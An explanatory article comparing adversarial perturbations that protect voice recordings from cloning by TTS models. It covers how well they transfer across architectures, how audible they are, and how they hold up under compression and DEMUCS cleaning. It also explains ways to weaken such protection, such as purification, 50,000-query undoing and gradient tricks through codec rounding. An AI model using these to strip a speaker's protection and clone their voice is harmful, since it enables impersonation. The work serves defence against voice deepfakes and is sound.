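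Wang, Guo and colleagues had much better results with single surrogates. When they optimised a perturbation against one of their three models and cloned with another, at most 15.2% of clones passed. When Yu and colleagues used only the AdaIN encoder, about 80% of SV2TTS clones still passed. However, the two groups used perturbations of different kinds and sizes. Some of the clones made by Wang, Guo and colleagues may also have failed because the models needed audio at different sampling rates. The researchers note that AutoVC produced poor speech from audio at the wrong rate.

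An ensemble can therefore work even if the defender guesses wrong about which speaker encoder the cloner uses, as long as that encoder relies on some of the same features as the surrogates. But AntiFake's four surrogates are all speaker encoders, so adding a fifth encoder would not aim the perturbation at the prompt route.

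## Do those perturbations still protect when the voice is copied from the prompt?

VALL-E and F5-TTS have no speaker encoder, so a perturbation that only moves a speaker embedding should not affect them. Yet in published tests, AntiFake, which optimises its perturbations against four speaker encoders, more than halved the speaker similarity of clones from three models without one. The protected recordings sounded clearly worse, and it is uncertain how much of the drop came from the perturbations transferring to these models and how much from ordinary noise damage.

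### The case for failure

In a model that uses only the prompt route, the clip $x$ affects the clone $y$ only through its tokens or frames $p=P(x)$, so a small change to the clip has the effect

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}$$

The defender, however, followed the gradient of an encoder $E$, which doesn't appear in this formula. In the linear example with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, a perturbation made for one encoder had no more effect than random noise on another whose weights had the same sign at only half the samples. If a prompt-based generator's response to the audio is equally unrelated to the encoder's, the perturbation will affect the generator no more than random noise would.

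This is roughly why Pal and colleagues see transfer across architectures as a "significant hurdle". The argument has had little testing. Of the ten defences in their overview, only two are listed as tested on F5-TTS.

The perturbations may also fail because the prompt spreads the voice over many spectrogram columns. If a perturbation makes 80% of the 600 columns in the colleague's clip resemble a stranger's speech and leaves the other 120 intact, an encoder that averages over the clip would produce a vector that mostly describes the stranger. A prompt-based model receives every column separately, so it still has 1.2 seconds of the colleague's real voice in its context. It might not use the intact columns, though, since nothing marks them as genuine.

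The third reason, which applies only to codec models, is that converting a clip to tokens can erase a small perturbation. In the earlier example with two small codebooks, the 16 values that the codec could rebuild are 1 apart, and the boundaries between them fall on whole numbers. Suppose the perturbation raises the value of every frame by 0.1. A frame then changes tokens only if its value was less than 0.1 below a whole number, which is true of about one frame in ten if the values are evenly spread. About 405 of the 450 frames in the colleague's clip therefore keep the same tokens, which carry no trace of the perturbation. Only about 11 frames change their first-codebook token, because those boundaries are 4 apart. The first codebook also mattered most when Wang and colleagues removed tokens from VALL-E's prompt.

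Rounding concentrates the perturbation in a few frames but does not remove it. The 45 frames that change each rise by 1, ten times the size of the perturbation, so the rebuilt values still rise by 0.1 on average over the clip.

Tokens from real codecs also change more readily than the example suggests. The watermark that Zhao, Meng and colleagues tested changed most of EnCodec's tokens without making the clones any less similar to the speaker. The defender's harder problem is that the new tokens may represent nearly the same voice. Infilling models such as F5-TTS take a spectrogram as input, which has no token boundaries.

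### Tests on models without a speaker encoder

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, tested this directly. They compared AntiFake with their own method, which combines three objectives:

$$L(x')=L_{\mathrm{asr}}(x')+\alpha L_{\mathrm{fea}}(x')+\beta L_{\mathrm{psy}}(x')$$

Here $x'$ is the protected clip, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term pushes a speech recogniser towards transcribing the clip as a false but readable sentence. The third penalises noise that the speech doesn't mask. The second, in the untargeted version, makes the clip's features less like the original's:

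$$L_{\mathrm{fea}}(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(E_i(x),E_i(x')\big)+\cos\big(M(x),M(x')\big)$$

The encoders $E_i$ come from VITS, GPT-SoVITS, CosyVoice and StyleTTS 2, plus a speaker verification network built on the speech model WavLM. $M$ computes MFCCs, a traditional set of numbers describing the broad shape of the spectrum in each short slice of sound. The targeted version instead pulls all these features towards the least similar speaker in a database. Both versions change each waveform sample by at most 0.031 and run for 500 steps, which takes around 100 seconds per recording.

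Zhang and colleagues added the MFCC term to change the tokens that language models receive. MFCCs are also closely related to the spectrogram that an infilling model takes as input. E2E-VGuard therefore partly targets the prompt route, which makes AntiFake the purer test of whether an attack on encoders transfers.

Three of the models they tested take the voice from context: F5-TTS and E2-TTS, which are infilling models, and VALLE-X, a multilingual relative of VALL-E. The table compares the SIM of their clones with that of clones from two models that use a speaker encoder.

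| Model | Source of the voice | Clean clip | AntiFake | E2E-VGuard, untargeted | E2E-VGuard, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | Prompt | 0.676 | 0.282 | 0.053 | 0.319 |
| E2-TTS | Prompt | 0.678 | 0.269 | 0.138 | 0.372 |
| VALLE-X | Prompt | 0.519 | 0.249 | 0.175 | 0.176 |
| XTTS | Encoder | 0.555 | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.455 |
| IndexTTS | Encoder | 0.674 | 0.147 | 0.196 | 0.441 |

AntiFake was less effective on the prompt-based models, which have no encoder to attack, but it still lowered SIM by 52% to 60%, compared with 65% on XTTS and 78% on IndexTTS. The untargeted version of E2E-VGuard did at least as well on the two infilling models as on the two encoder-based ones, cutting SIM by 92% on F5-TTS and 80% on E2-TTS.

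The difference between 0.28 and 0.05 matters because Zhang and colleagues count two recordings as coming from different people when their score is below 0.25. Clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings average well below that threshold for XTTS and IndexTTS, but just above it for F5-TTS and E2-TTS. Scores vary around the average, so some of those clones would fail a voice check and others would pass, and a scammer can generate several and pick the best.

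All these figures seem to come from one LibriTTS speaker, because Zhang and colleagues describe their LibriTTS data as single-speaker. They used multi-speaker datasets only with models fine-tuned on the protected recordings. Fine-tuning is easier to disrupt in some ways than copying a voice from the prompt, and harder in others.

The tests also included systems that can use both routes, such as CosyVoice, whose flow model can receive the clip's spectrogram as well as a speaker embedding. After further training on clean recordings, CosyVoice's clones had a SIM of 0.700. Training on protected recordings instead lowered this to 0.232 with AntiFake and 0.091 with untargeted E2E-VGuard. The spectrogram might have preserved the speaker's voice after a perturbation spoiled the embedding, but apparently it did not. However, the training also exposed the model's weights to the perturbations, so these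 results don't establish what would happen in a single zero-shot request.

E2E-VGuard had a similar effect on commercial services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, lowering average SIM across the three from 0.689 to 0.203. This test is closer to the colleague's situation because nobody outside the companies knows which route the services use. The test may not be fully black-box, though, because Alibaba developed CosyVoice, whose speaker encoder is one of E2E-VGuard's surrogates.

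### How audible the protection is

AntiFake's protected recordings had a PESQ of 1.759, compared with 1.949 for untargeted E2E-VGuard and 2.324 for targeted E2E-VGuard, on a scale that goes up to 4.5. All three scores are poor and fall below the 2.4 to 2.9 at which Silence-the-Mimic's perturbations were already probably audible, although the targeted version is only just below that range.

Thirty-six volunteers gave three recordings protected with the untargeted version an average rating of 3.52 out of 5, against 4.79 for the originals. A drop of more than a point means that people noticed something, although Zhang and colleagues conclude in one place that the noise escapes human hearing. Elsewhere they require only that the recording remain usable, and the ratings support that. The colleague could post his conference talk in this condition and people would follow it, but a professional narrator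 or podcaster would probably not accept the loss in quality.

The loss of audio quality also matters when judging whether the protection transfers, because a perturbation loud enough to annoy listeners may spoil a clone for reasons unrelated to speaker identity.

### Does a false transcript spoil the clone?

Prompt-based models usually need a transcript of the clip, and most cloners would get it from a speech recogniser. E2E-VGuard is designed to make that recogniser return the wrong sentence. If this works as intended, it should raise WER on models that need the transcript but not on the others. WER on the five models above was as follows.

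| Model | Clean clip | AntiFake | E2E-VGuard, untargeted | E2E-VGuard, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 4.3% | 4.3% | 10.8% | 70.0% |
| E2-TTS | 5.4% | 4.0% | 7.1% | 84.9% |
| VALLE-X | 14.5% | 96.5% | 129.5% | 88.7% |
| XTTS | 1.3% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| IndexTTS | 3.5% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

(WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

The last column fits the prediction well. With targeted protection, F5-TTS got 70% of words wrong, while XTTS, which works from a summary of the clip's sound and doesn't use a transcript, got 3% wrong. The mechanism is also plausible, because F5-TTS has to line up the transcript with the clip's frames before it can continue with the new sentence. Baroudi and colleagues found that a single false word in the transcript made Qwen3-TTS repeat or invent words more often.

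The untargeted version attacks the same recogniser, yet WER on F5-TTS and E2-TTS stayed around 10%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the recogniser returned the false sentence, so the untargeted attack may have failed more often. Sentence length may also explain the difference. The untargeted version uses a false sentence of the same length as the real one, whereas the targeted version uses whatever the other speaker said. A model that matches text to frames may make fewer errors when the false sentence is the right length.

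AntiFake isn't designed to fool a speech recogniser, but it raised WER on VALLE-X to 96.5%, higher than targeted E2E-VGuard did. AntiFake's noise may have confused the recogniser anyway, or the perturbed tokens may have disrupted the model directly. In either case, E2E-VGuard's high WER on VALLE-X is not evidence that its attack on the transcript caused the errors.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two causes in one test, in which they trained GPT-SoVITS further on the protected recordings. With the correct transcripts, WER was still 40% for one version of E2E-VGuard and 74% for the other, compared with 3.4% for unprotected recordings. The SIM scores printed beside these figures suggest that the labels were swapped, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which version. The false transcript therefore explains only part of the damage on GPT-SoVITS. Nobody seems to have repeated the test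 on F5-TTS, where the transcript seems to matter most.

That gap matters because a cloner can type out the words of a short clip, or use a different recogniser that might return the right sentence. E2E-VGuard's main results depend on fooling one recogniser, Wav2vec2. Zhang et al. also tested six others, but made new perturbations for each one. These tests show that many recognisers can be fooled, but not that the colleague could fool one he hadn't chosen in advance.

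If a cloner corrects the transcript on F5-TTS, only the voice protection might remain. For the targeted version, that is a SIM of 0.319, which is worse than AntiFake. On XTTS, the targeted version barely protects the speaker, with a SIM of 0.455 and nearly every word correct. The untargeted version is more audible, but it is the better choice for a speaker who wants to hide their identity.

### Transfer or just noise?

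A lower SIM on F5-TTS doesn't prove that F5-TTS and the surrogate encoders respond to the same features, because any sufficiently loud noise makes a voice harder to copy. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the perturbations with random noise of the same loudness on the same model in these tests.

Their protected recordings were fairly noisy. The signal-to-noise ratio was 12.8 decibels for AntiFake, so the speech had about 19 times the power of the perturbation. For untargeted E2E-VGuard it was 18.5 decibels, or about 71 times. Jin and colleagues mixed reference clips with everyday sounds such as traffic and cafeteria chatter at a ratio of 10 decibels, which made the noise slightly louder than AntiFake's perturbation. Roughly half of their 18 models showed no significant change in WER, but the others got worse to varying degrees, and many copied the speaker's acoustic characteristics less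 accurately.

SIM can fall sharply even when a perturbation does not target speaker identity. In an ablation test of E2E-VGuard, Zhang and colleagues removed the term that targets speaker features, leaving a perturbation aimed at the words. SIM still fell from 0.710 to 0.177 on VITS and from 0.685 to 0.409 on GPT-SoVITS. Both models had trained on the protected recordings with false transcripts, so the clones may have been too garbled for any speaker encoder to match to anybody.

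Two observations suggest that noise alone doesn't explain the results on the infilling models. First, AntiFake left WER on F5-TTS at 4.3% and slightly improved it on E2-TTS. The clones spoke the right sentence clearly enough for a recogniser to follow, which would be unexpected if noise had overwhelmed the model. Second, untargeted E2E-VGuard was quieter than AntiFake but lowered SIM much further, so the content of a perturbation evidently matters as well as its loudness.

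We can reasonably expect some transfer. An encoder and an infilling model receive the same sound, and both have to learn which features stay constant for one speaker, the encoder to tell speakers apart and the infilling model to predict missing speech. A perturbation that misleads several different encoders may do so by altering cues that both kinds of model use, such as the spectral peaks produced by the shape of the vocal tract. Zhang and colleagues give roughly this explanation, crediting the ensemble of encoders with hiding or changing the speaker's timbre. But they ran their ablations on VITS and GPT-SoVITS, whose own encoders are in the ensemble, and removed the encoders and the MFCC term together. The ablations therefore can't show whether the encoders or the MFCC term worked on F5-TTS.

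### When the scorer is also fooled

SIM is computed with a speaker encoder, and these perturbations are designed to mislead speaker encoders. This is usually harmless, because the encoder processes the clone and not the protected clip. But prompt-based models continue the recording they are given, including its background. VALL-E, for example, produced reverberant speech from a reverberant clip. Such a model might copy part of the perturbation into the clone along with the voice, which could distort the SIM score.

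A speaker verification score could fall even though the voice sounds the same. VSMask's perturbation made a verification system much less accurate on genuine speech. If a perturbation can stop a system from recognising a person's own recording, a perfect copy of that recording, noise included, would fail in the same way. A bank's voice check might reject the clone, but a family member would still recognise the voice.

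How serious this is depends on how closely the scorer resembles the surrogates. Zhang and colleagues scored clones with ECAPA-TDNN, a verification network that was not one of their surrogates. But it was trained for the same task as two of them, and AntiFake's success with ensembles depends on such networks having much in common.

The overlap is closer in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues. They optimised Enkidu, which repeats one learned pattern through a person's recordings, against a speaker recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit. They then measured SIM with SpeechBrain's version of ECAPA-TDNN, which may be the same network. That would matter little for a model with its own speaker encoder, but it could make Enkidu look more effective than it is on a prompt-based model that copies background sound.

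Listeners could settle the matter, but the volunteers in the E2E-VGuard study were asked only about the clones' sound quality and whether the words matched the text, not whose voice they heard. Another useful control would be to reverse the perturbation in time before adding it to the speech. The reversed version would have the same loudness and mix of frequencies but would no longer fit the speech it was optimised for. If F5-TTS produced much better clones with the reversed perturbation than with the original, most of the original effect was not due to plain noise.

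### Comparing 18 models

The benchmark by Jin and colleagues covers 18 models, more than any other test here, and includes plain noise. They applied several perturbations to LibriTTS clips and cloned from each with every model. SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC were generally the most disruptive. Both are optimised against a complete speech generator instead of a speaker encoder, so their results are little evidence of whether encoder-based perturbations transfer. Enkidu is the only method tested that attacks a speaker encoder directly.

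The baseline is random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.031, which is also the most that SPEC may change any sample. This makes the baseline demanding, because SPEC's perturbation can have at most as much power as the noise, and only if every sample changes by the full 0.031. In a recording whose speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, the noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 decibels. If SPEC reduces similarity more than this noise does, the reason can't be that its perturbation is louder.

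MOSS-TTSD, which predicts codec tokens, and Spark-TTS, which summarises the speaker in global tokens, did badly with both noisy and adversarial clips. They were unreliable even with clean clips, getting 38% and 33% of words wrong. A defender who tested only an optimised perturbation on them could easily mistake the models' fragility for evidence that the perturbation transfers to them.

Each model's clean score also limits what a perturbation can appear to achieve. With unprotected LibriTTS clips, StyleTTS 2 had a SIM of only 0.23 and F5-TTS 0.56. If a perturbation lowered both by 0.10, StyleTTS 2 would lose 43% of its score and F5-TTS only 18%. If it instead lowered both to 0.15, F5-TTS would lose five times as much similarity as StyleTTS 2, and the raw drops would make F5-TTS, the prompt-based model, look far easier to defend. Rejection rates have the same weakness, because the verification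 system accepted only 39% of StyleTTS 2's clones without any protection, compared with 94% for F5-TTS.

Jin and colleagues group the benchmark's models by how they generate speech, not by which of the two routes they use. They put XTTS, which condenses the clip into a few vectors, with models that predict codec tokens, and StyleTTS 2 with F5-TTS. An average for either group would mix models that have a speaker encoder with models that don't. The useful comparison is between individual models, each measured against its own scores with clean clips and with Gaussian noise.

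Results for the same model also vary between studies. With clean LibriTTS clips, Spark-TTS had a WER of 1.3% and a SIM of 0.666 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but 33% and 0.41 in the benchmark. Both studies used the same size of Whisper recogniser for WER and ECAPA-TDNN for SIM. The benchmark used 40 speakers and deliberately paired clips with unfamiliar texts, which may account for much of the difference. The AntiFake results on F5-TTS come from the more favourable of these two set-ups, and a model that clones less reliably from clean clips might react differently to the same perturbation.

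### After compression and cleaning

A perturbation that works on the prompt route must still work after the file is compressed or re-recorded. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-SoVITS, again with further training on the protected recordings. MP3 compression raised SIM from 0.074 to 0.154 and reduced WER from 69% to 42%, so the voice stayed well hidden but the words became clearer. Playing the recordings through a laptop and capturing them with phones a metre away helped the cloner even less. SIM averaged 0.068, compared with 0.485 for unprotected recordings captured the same way.

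Cleaning with DEMUCS weakened the protection more. On GPT-SoVITS, SIM rose to 0.243, just under the 0.25 threshold, and WER dropped to 23%. On VITS, SIM rose to 0.261, just over the threshold.

Jin and colleagues used the same program, DEMUCS, on clips protected with SPEC and cloned from them without further training. It slightly improved the clones from some models, but in most cases they remained less natural and less similar to the speaker than clones from clean clips. DEMUCS itself may have caused part of that loss, because it ran at a reduced sampling rate and can remove some of the voice along with the noise. It was built to remove ordinary background sounds, and Pal and colleagues warn that newer purification methods can remove protective perturbations while preserving the speaker's identity.

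## What do perturbations aimed at the codec or the whole generator protect?

SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC, which did the most damage in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, target the speech a model produces rather than a speaker encoder. Every cloning system produces speech, whichever route carries the voice, so such a perturbation could in principle work on both routes. Other methods interfere with the steps of a diffusion model or make their changes inside a codec. Researchers have tested few of these methods on both routes.

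### Making the generator produce noise

*SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to stop a different kind of cloner, one who trains a model further on the speaker's recordings. A model learns little from a recording on which its loss is already low, so the method looks for a perturbation that lowers the loss in advance. It also adds a pull towards noise, to make whatever the model does learn useless.

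The defender passes the protected recording and its transcript through a surrogate text-to-speech model, BERT-VITS2. Let $x'$ be the spectrogram of the protected recording, $\hat x$ the spectrogram of the surrogate's output and $z$ the spectrogram of random noise. SPEC changes the recording to reduce

$$L_{\mathrm{SPEC}}=\lVert x'-\hat x\rVert_1+\beta\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat x,z)+\lVert\hat x-z\rVert_1\big)$$

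where the single-subscript bars add up absolute differences, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $\beta$ is 10. Suppose one cell has the value 5 in the protected recording, 4.5 in the surrogate's output and 1 in the noise. Leaving out the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term, the loss for that cell is 0.5 + 10 × 3.5 = 35.5. If a new perturbation makes the surrogate produce 3, the loss falls to 2 + 10 × 2 = 22, although the output now matches the recording less well. The pull towards noise dominates.

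The defender needs gradients through the whole generator, but doesn't need to know how it represents a speaker. Zhang and colleagues chose the spectrogram distance because most text-to-speech models learn to reproduce real speech, whereas other parts of BERT-VITS2's training loss have no counterpart in other models. Perturbation also reduced this distance from 98.8 to 16.7 in 100 rounds, while the other parts of the loss hardly changed.

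They also tested zero-shot cloning on five models not used in the optimisation. On F5-TTS, which takes the voice from the prompt, SIM fell from 0.885 to 0.094. FishSpeech's clones stayed the most similar to the speaker, with a SIM of 0.301, so XTTS, which uses an encoder, scored lower than that. SPEC has therefore been tested on both routes. FishSpeech is the only one of the five that continues from the clip's codec tokens, and its clones stayed above the 0.25 that Zhang and colleagues treat as a successful copy. Converting the clip to tokens may have removed some of the perturbation, but one model is too few to tell.

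In a further test on one recording, the cloner tried to undo the protection by making 50,000 queries to a speaker recogniser and a quality estimator. SIM on FishSpeech rose from 0.168 to 0.252, still well below the 0.561 for the original recording.

Zhang and colleagues did not include random noise as a comparison in the zero-shot tests. In the tests with further training, random noise lowered SIM on LibriTTS 20% to 43% as much as SPEC did, depending on the model. They also report only SIM for zero-shot cloning, so it is unclear whether F5-TTS produced noise, as intended, or clear speech in a different voice.

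SPEC may have a weakness on the embedding route. Its protected recordings had a speaker similarity of 0.859 to the originals, compared with 0.719 for AntiFake, so the verification network still recognised the speaker. CosyVoice 2 takes its speaker embedding from a similar network. If the colleague protected his talk with SPEC, CosyVoice 2 might receive damaged tokens and frames but a nearly correct speaker embedding. XTTS doesn't settle whether this would happen, because its encoder was trained with its generator and may react differently.

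Listeners rated the naturalness of the protected recordings at 3.19 out of 5, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the perturbation is imperceptible. When asked about the speaker's identity, they answered that the voice was still the same about 98% of the time.

### One perturbation for several clips

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CloneShield*, also optimise against the generator's output, but they use the same model that the cloner will use. They begin with one perturbation $\delta$ shared by up to five clips, which can come from different speakers. Each clip $x_i$ has its own loss $L_i$, computed from the clone of $x_i+\delta$. A change that helps to protect one clip may expose another, so at every step the software looks for weights $\alpha_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimise

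$$\Big\lVert\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla_\delta L_i\Big\rVert^2$$

It then moves the perturbation against the weighted sum of the gradients. Suppose the perturbation had two numbers and the gradients for two clips were (5, 1) and (−1, 1). Equal weights would give (2, 1). A step against that direction would lower the loss for the first clip but raise it for the second, because the dot product of (2, 1) with the second gradient is negative: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. Weights of 1/6 and 5/6 give (0, 1), the shortest possible combination, and a step against it lowers both losses by the same amount.

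A second stage adjusts the perturbation separately for each clip. It keeps the clip's spectrogram close to the original while pushing the clone away from the one an unprotected clip would produce, so the defender has to run the cloning model on every recording. "Universal" in the paper's title refers to speakers and sentences. Li and colleagues say the method works well when tailored to individual models, which is very different from the black-box case.

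The abstract reports a PESQ of 3.90 for protected recordings and a similarity of 0.08 for the clones. Both figures are for YourTTS on LibriSpeech, and the results for the other two models were worse on the same recordings.

| Model | PESQ of the protected clip | Speaker similarity of the clone | Clones counted as protected | Wrong characters in the clone, before and after protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
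| YourTTS | 3.90 | 0.08 | 100% | 6.8%, 85.3% |
| XTTSv2 | 2.50 | 0.26 | 96.0% | 14.8%, 20.3% |
| IndexTTS | 2.49 | 0.38 | 79.3% | 0.1%, 16.1% |

The loss of similarity is real on all three. Li and colleagues also cloned from clips that carried only a watermark, and those clones had similarities of 0.70 to 0.76. But the PESQ of 1.07 is weak evidence for their claim that the clones' quality collapses, because the clones of watermarked clips scored only 1.13 to 1.40. PESQ compares two recordings moment by moment, and two separately generated readings of a sentence rarely line up, so even a good clone will score badly.

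All three models condense the clip before generating. YourTTS uses one vector, XTTS uses a few, and IndexTTS also has an encoder. The formulas in the paper assume that cloning starts with a speaker encoder, but the method doesn't need one because the loss is computed only from the output. A defender could follow the gradient through the visible frames of F5-TTS in the same way, but Li and colleagues report no results for the prompt route.

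CloneShield also shows that one verification network's score is a poor guide to how another network will respond. In its YourTTS test, the scoring network gave the protected clips a similarity of 0.93 to the originals, yet the clones lost the voice almost entirely. The optimisation had used gradients from YourTTS's encoder, so it could change that encoder's output while barely affecting the scorer's. SPEC's score of 0.859 is therefore a reason for concern about the embedding route, but it doesn't prove that the embedding is usable.

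### Disturbing a diffusion model

Like flow-matching models, diffusion models generate speech by refining noise in steps. Hu, Wu and colleagues argue in *VoiceCloak* that earlier defences don't suit diffusion models for two reasons. First, gradients have to pass back through many steps and may fade. Second, the model uses the reference clip throughout generation, so no single module handles the speaker, and breaking one module doesn't stop the cloning.

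Their perturbation pursues four objectives together:

- It moves the clip's features in WavLM, a general speech model, away from the speaker and towards the average for a person of the opposite gender.
- It changes what the generator's attention layers take from the clip. These layers work out which parts of the clip matter for each part of the new speech.
- It enlarges the score, which is the model's estimate of the direction from the noisy mixture towards realistic speech.
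- It makes the network's internal signals resemble those that it produces for pure noise.

Enlarging the score makes generation overshoot. In the earlier flow-matching example, the mixture halfway along the path was 1, and a direction of 4 led to the correct value, 3. A direction of 8 would lead to 5. VoiceCloak makes the gradient problem easier to handle by computing its losses at only six early steps of the 100 that generation takes.

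Hu and colleagues tested the method on voice conversion, not text-to-speech. They optimised the perturbations against DiffVC, the same model they tested. The table shows how often a verification system accepted the clones as the speaker, and an automatic estimate of the clones' quality out of 5.

| Objectives used | Clones accepted | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 76.5% | 3.96 |
| Speaker features | 8.6% | 3.57 |
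| Attention | 16.2% | 2.96 |
| Speaker features and attention | 11.0% | 2.85 |
| Score | 31.8% | 2.68 |
| Internal signals | 23.0% | 2.44 |
| All four | 11.4% | 2.36 |

Targeting the speaker features alone protected identity best, and that objective is the most like those of the older defences. The objectives designed for diffusion models mainly made the clones sound worse. The older methods also worked better than the argument implies. VoiceGuard, for example, cut acceptance to 16.5%, though its protected recordings had a PESQ of 2.15, against 3.22 for VoiceCloak. Hu and colleagues count a defence as successful only if the clone both fails verification and sounds poor. VoiceCloak's clear lead is on this combined measure, where it scores 71% against 43% for VoiceGuard.

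The perturbation changes each sample by at most 0.002, about a fifteenth of SafeSpeech's limit. It also transferred to two other diffusion models for voice conversion, where the verification system accepted 14% and 17% of clones.

These results are partly relevant to the prompt route, because DiffVC's attention layers use features of the reference clip during generation. F5-TTS and Voicebox also keep the clip available at every step. A defender could try to enlarge their predicted direction $v_\theta$ instead of the score, but this is untested. The speaker-feature objective should give some protection on the embedding route. Without it, a perturbation could damage the attention layers and leave a separate speaker embedding largely intact.

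### Making the change inside a codec

The perturbations described so far add numbers directly to the waveform. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *RoVo*, instead run the recording through a codec's encoder, change the resulting vectors and decode them:

$$x'=\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+\delta\big)$$

One defence changes the codec's vectors because cleaning programs easily separate AntiFake's noise from speech. The decoder turns these changes into changes in features of the speech itself, such as its resonances, which a cleaning program is less likely to remove.

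A similar argument applies to compression. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that take audio as input, attributes a perturbation's survival mainly to where it is made. Suppose a codec could describe each frame of 320 samples with only 128 numbers, and removed any sound they can't describe. Random waveform noise would be spread over all 320 dimensions and lose about 60% of its power. A change to the 128 numbers would lose nothing, because the decoder can only produce sounds that the codec can keep.

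In real codecs, rounding to codebook entries can still erase part of the change, and another codec may preserve different sounds. The attack in that paper also had to be optimised against compression at several bitrates, because Opus, a codec for calls and streaming, discards high frequencies at low bitrates. Even if a perturbation survives encoding, the new tokens may represent the same voice, as they did with the watermark that Zhao, Meng and colleagues tested on VALL-E.

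RoVo uses the codec only to shape the perturbation, which is still meant to mislead a speaker encoder. The optimisation alternates between disrupting the speaker's identity and preserving sound quality. The current abstract of *RoVo* reports an average defence success rate of 88.0% across several cloning models. The demonstration page has samples from three systems, AVC, RTVC and YourTTS, and none from a codec language model. RoVo's use of "codec embeddings" therefore does not show that it protects against VALL-E.

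### Live speech, and a speaker embedding that survived

Liu, Dong and colleagues, in *SpeechShield*, presented at a conference on dependable systems in 2026, also optimise in a compressed space, using an encoder and decoder like a codec's. Their aim is to blur the harmonics, the evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum that give a voice much of its character. One of their losses uses spectral flatness, which is the geometric mean of the strengths in a frame divided by the ordinary mean:

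$$\mathrm{SFM}=\frac{\big(\prod_{f=1}^{F}M_f\big)^{1/F}}{\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}M_f}$$

Here $M_f$ is the strength at frequency $f$. For a frame with only two frequencies, of strengths 1 and 9, the geometric mean is 3, the ordinary mean is 5 and the flatness is 0.6. Strengths of 4 and 6 have the same ordinary mean but a flatness of 0.98. The perturbation pushes the output of a surrogate, again BERT-VITS2, towards flat frames. Other terms add energy around the first six harmonics, make the surrogate fit the protected speech more easily than the original, and keep the words intelligible.

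For live use, Liu and colleagues learn a starting perturbation from the speaker's recordings in advance, so new speech needs only about ten further steps. On an expensive data-centre graphics card, processing took 40% to 56% of the audio's duration, compared with more than three times the duration for SafeSpeech. There is still a delay. The software needed 1.9 seconds to reach strong protection for segments averaging 3.4 seconds, and 0.65 seconds to reach weaker protection for a 0.9-second segment.

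The main tests all involve further training on protected recordings. Across five models trained on protected LibriTTS speech, SIM averaged 0.09. Cleaning the recordings with DEMUCS hardly helped the cloner. After training on cleaned recordings, BERT-VITS2 got 93% of words wrong with SpeechShield, 51% with SafeSpeech and 34% with AntiFake. SIM was 0.13, 0.30 and 0.39, respectively.

The perturbation greatly reduces the quality of the speech. The signal-to-noise ratio was about −2.5 decibels, so the perturbation had nearly 1.8 times the power of the speech. That ratio overstates the audible degradation, because a decoder can shift the waveform without changing the sound much, and every shift counts as noise. But the speech also scored only 2.12 out of 5 on an automatic estimate of naturalness, compared with 3.23 for recordings with random noise. The colleague might accept that quality for a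 recording he had to publish and badly wanted to protect, but he would hardly want it for a live talk.

Liu and colleagues also ran a small test that bears directly on the embedding route. They gave protected clips to Seed-VC, a voice conversion model, without any further training. Over ten trials, SIM stayed at 0.79. They then added a term that penalises similarity between the embeddings of the protected clip $\tilde x$ and the original $x$:

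$$L_{sv}=\max\big(0,\cos(e(\tilde x),e(x))-m\big)$$

The encoder $e$ is ECAPA-TDNN, and the penalty stops when the similarity falls below $m$, a value between 0 and 0.2. With a weight of only 0.1 on this term, SIM fell to 0.19 and WER rose from 32% to 78%.

Their explanation is that voice conversion models rely on an embedding pooled over time, which the original perturbation had left usable. A perturbation loud enough to ruin the words and harmonics for one kind of model preserved nearly all the information another kind needed to copy the voice. This is the reverse of the worry about encoder-based defences.

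The test doesn't isolate the embedding route, however. Seed-VC also keeps frames of the reference clip in context, so the voice may have survived through those frames too. The other models had trained on the protected recordings and Seed-VC had not, which could explain part of the difference. Because the new term uses ECAPA-TDNN, the network that Liu and colleagues use to measure SIM, the low SIM after adding it may overstate the protection. The sharp rise in WER is better evidence that the extra term changed what Seed-VC produced. Even so, a defender who already optimises against a generator can add an encoder term with little extra work, and this evidence suggests that they should.

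### Getting a gradient through the tokens

Nobody seems to have published a perturbation optimised directly against a codec language model such as VALL-E. One obstacle is the codec's rounding step, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

The simplest way round this is to round as usual when computing the output, but compute the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. In the earlier example with two codebooks, the gradient would then imply that raising a frame from 7.3 to 7.4 raises the rebuilt value by 0.1. The value actually stays at 7.5, but the estimate is right on average over larger changes, and it gives the optimisation a direction.

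Another way is to soften the rounding. Instead of returning the nearest entry, the codebook returns a weighted average in which closer entries count for more:

$$\tilde c(v)=\sum_{w\in C}\frac{\exp(-\lVert v-w\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_{u\in C}\exp(-\lVert v-u\rVert^2/\tau)}\,w$$

The number $\tau$ sets how soft the choice is. With the entries 0, 4, 8 and 12 and $\tau$ equal to 4, a frame value of 6.5 gives about 6.93 and a value of 6.4 gives about 6.76. Ordinary rounding would give 8 both times. The difference between the soft outputs lets the software detect that lowering the value brings the frame closer to a switch from 8 to 4.

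The choice between these methods affects what a test appears to show. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied codecs as a way to remove adversarial noise from audio before speech recognition. Against attacks designed without regard to the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks gave the fewest recognition errors. An attack with softened rounding removed most of that advantage. Prescott and colleagues warn that the simple method can make a codec look more robust than it is. If a defender used the simple method against VALL-E and failed, the gradient could be at fault rather than the idea of attacking the tokens.

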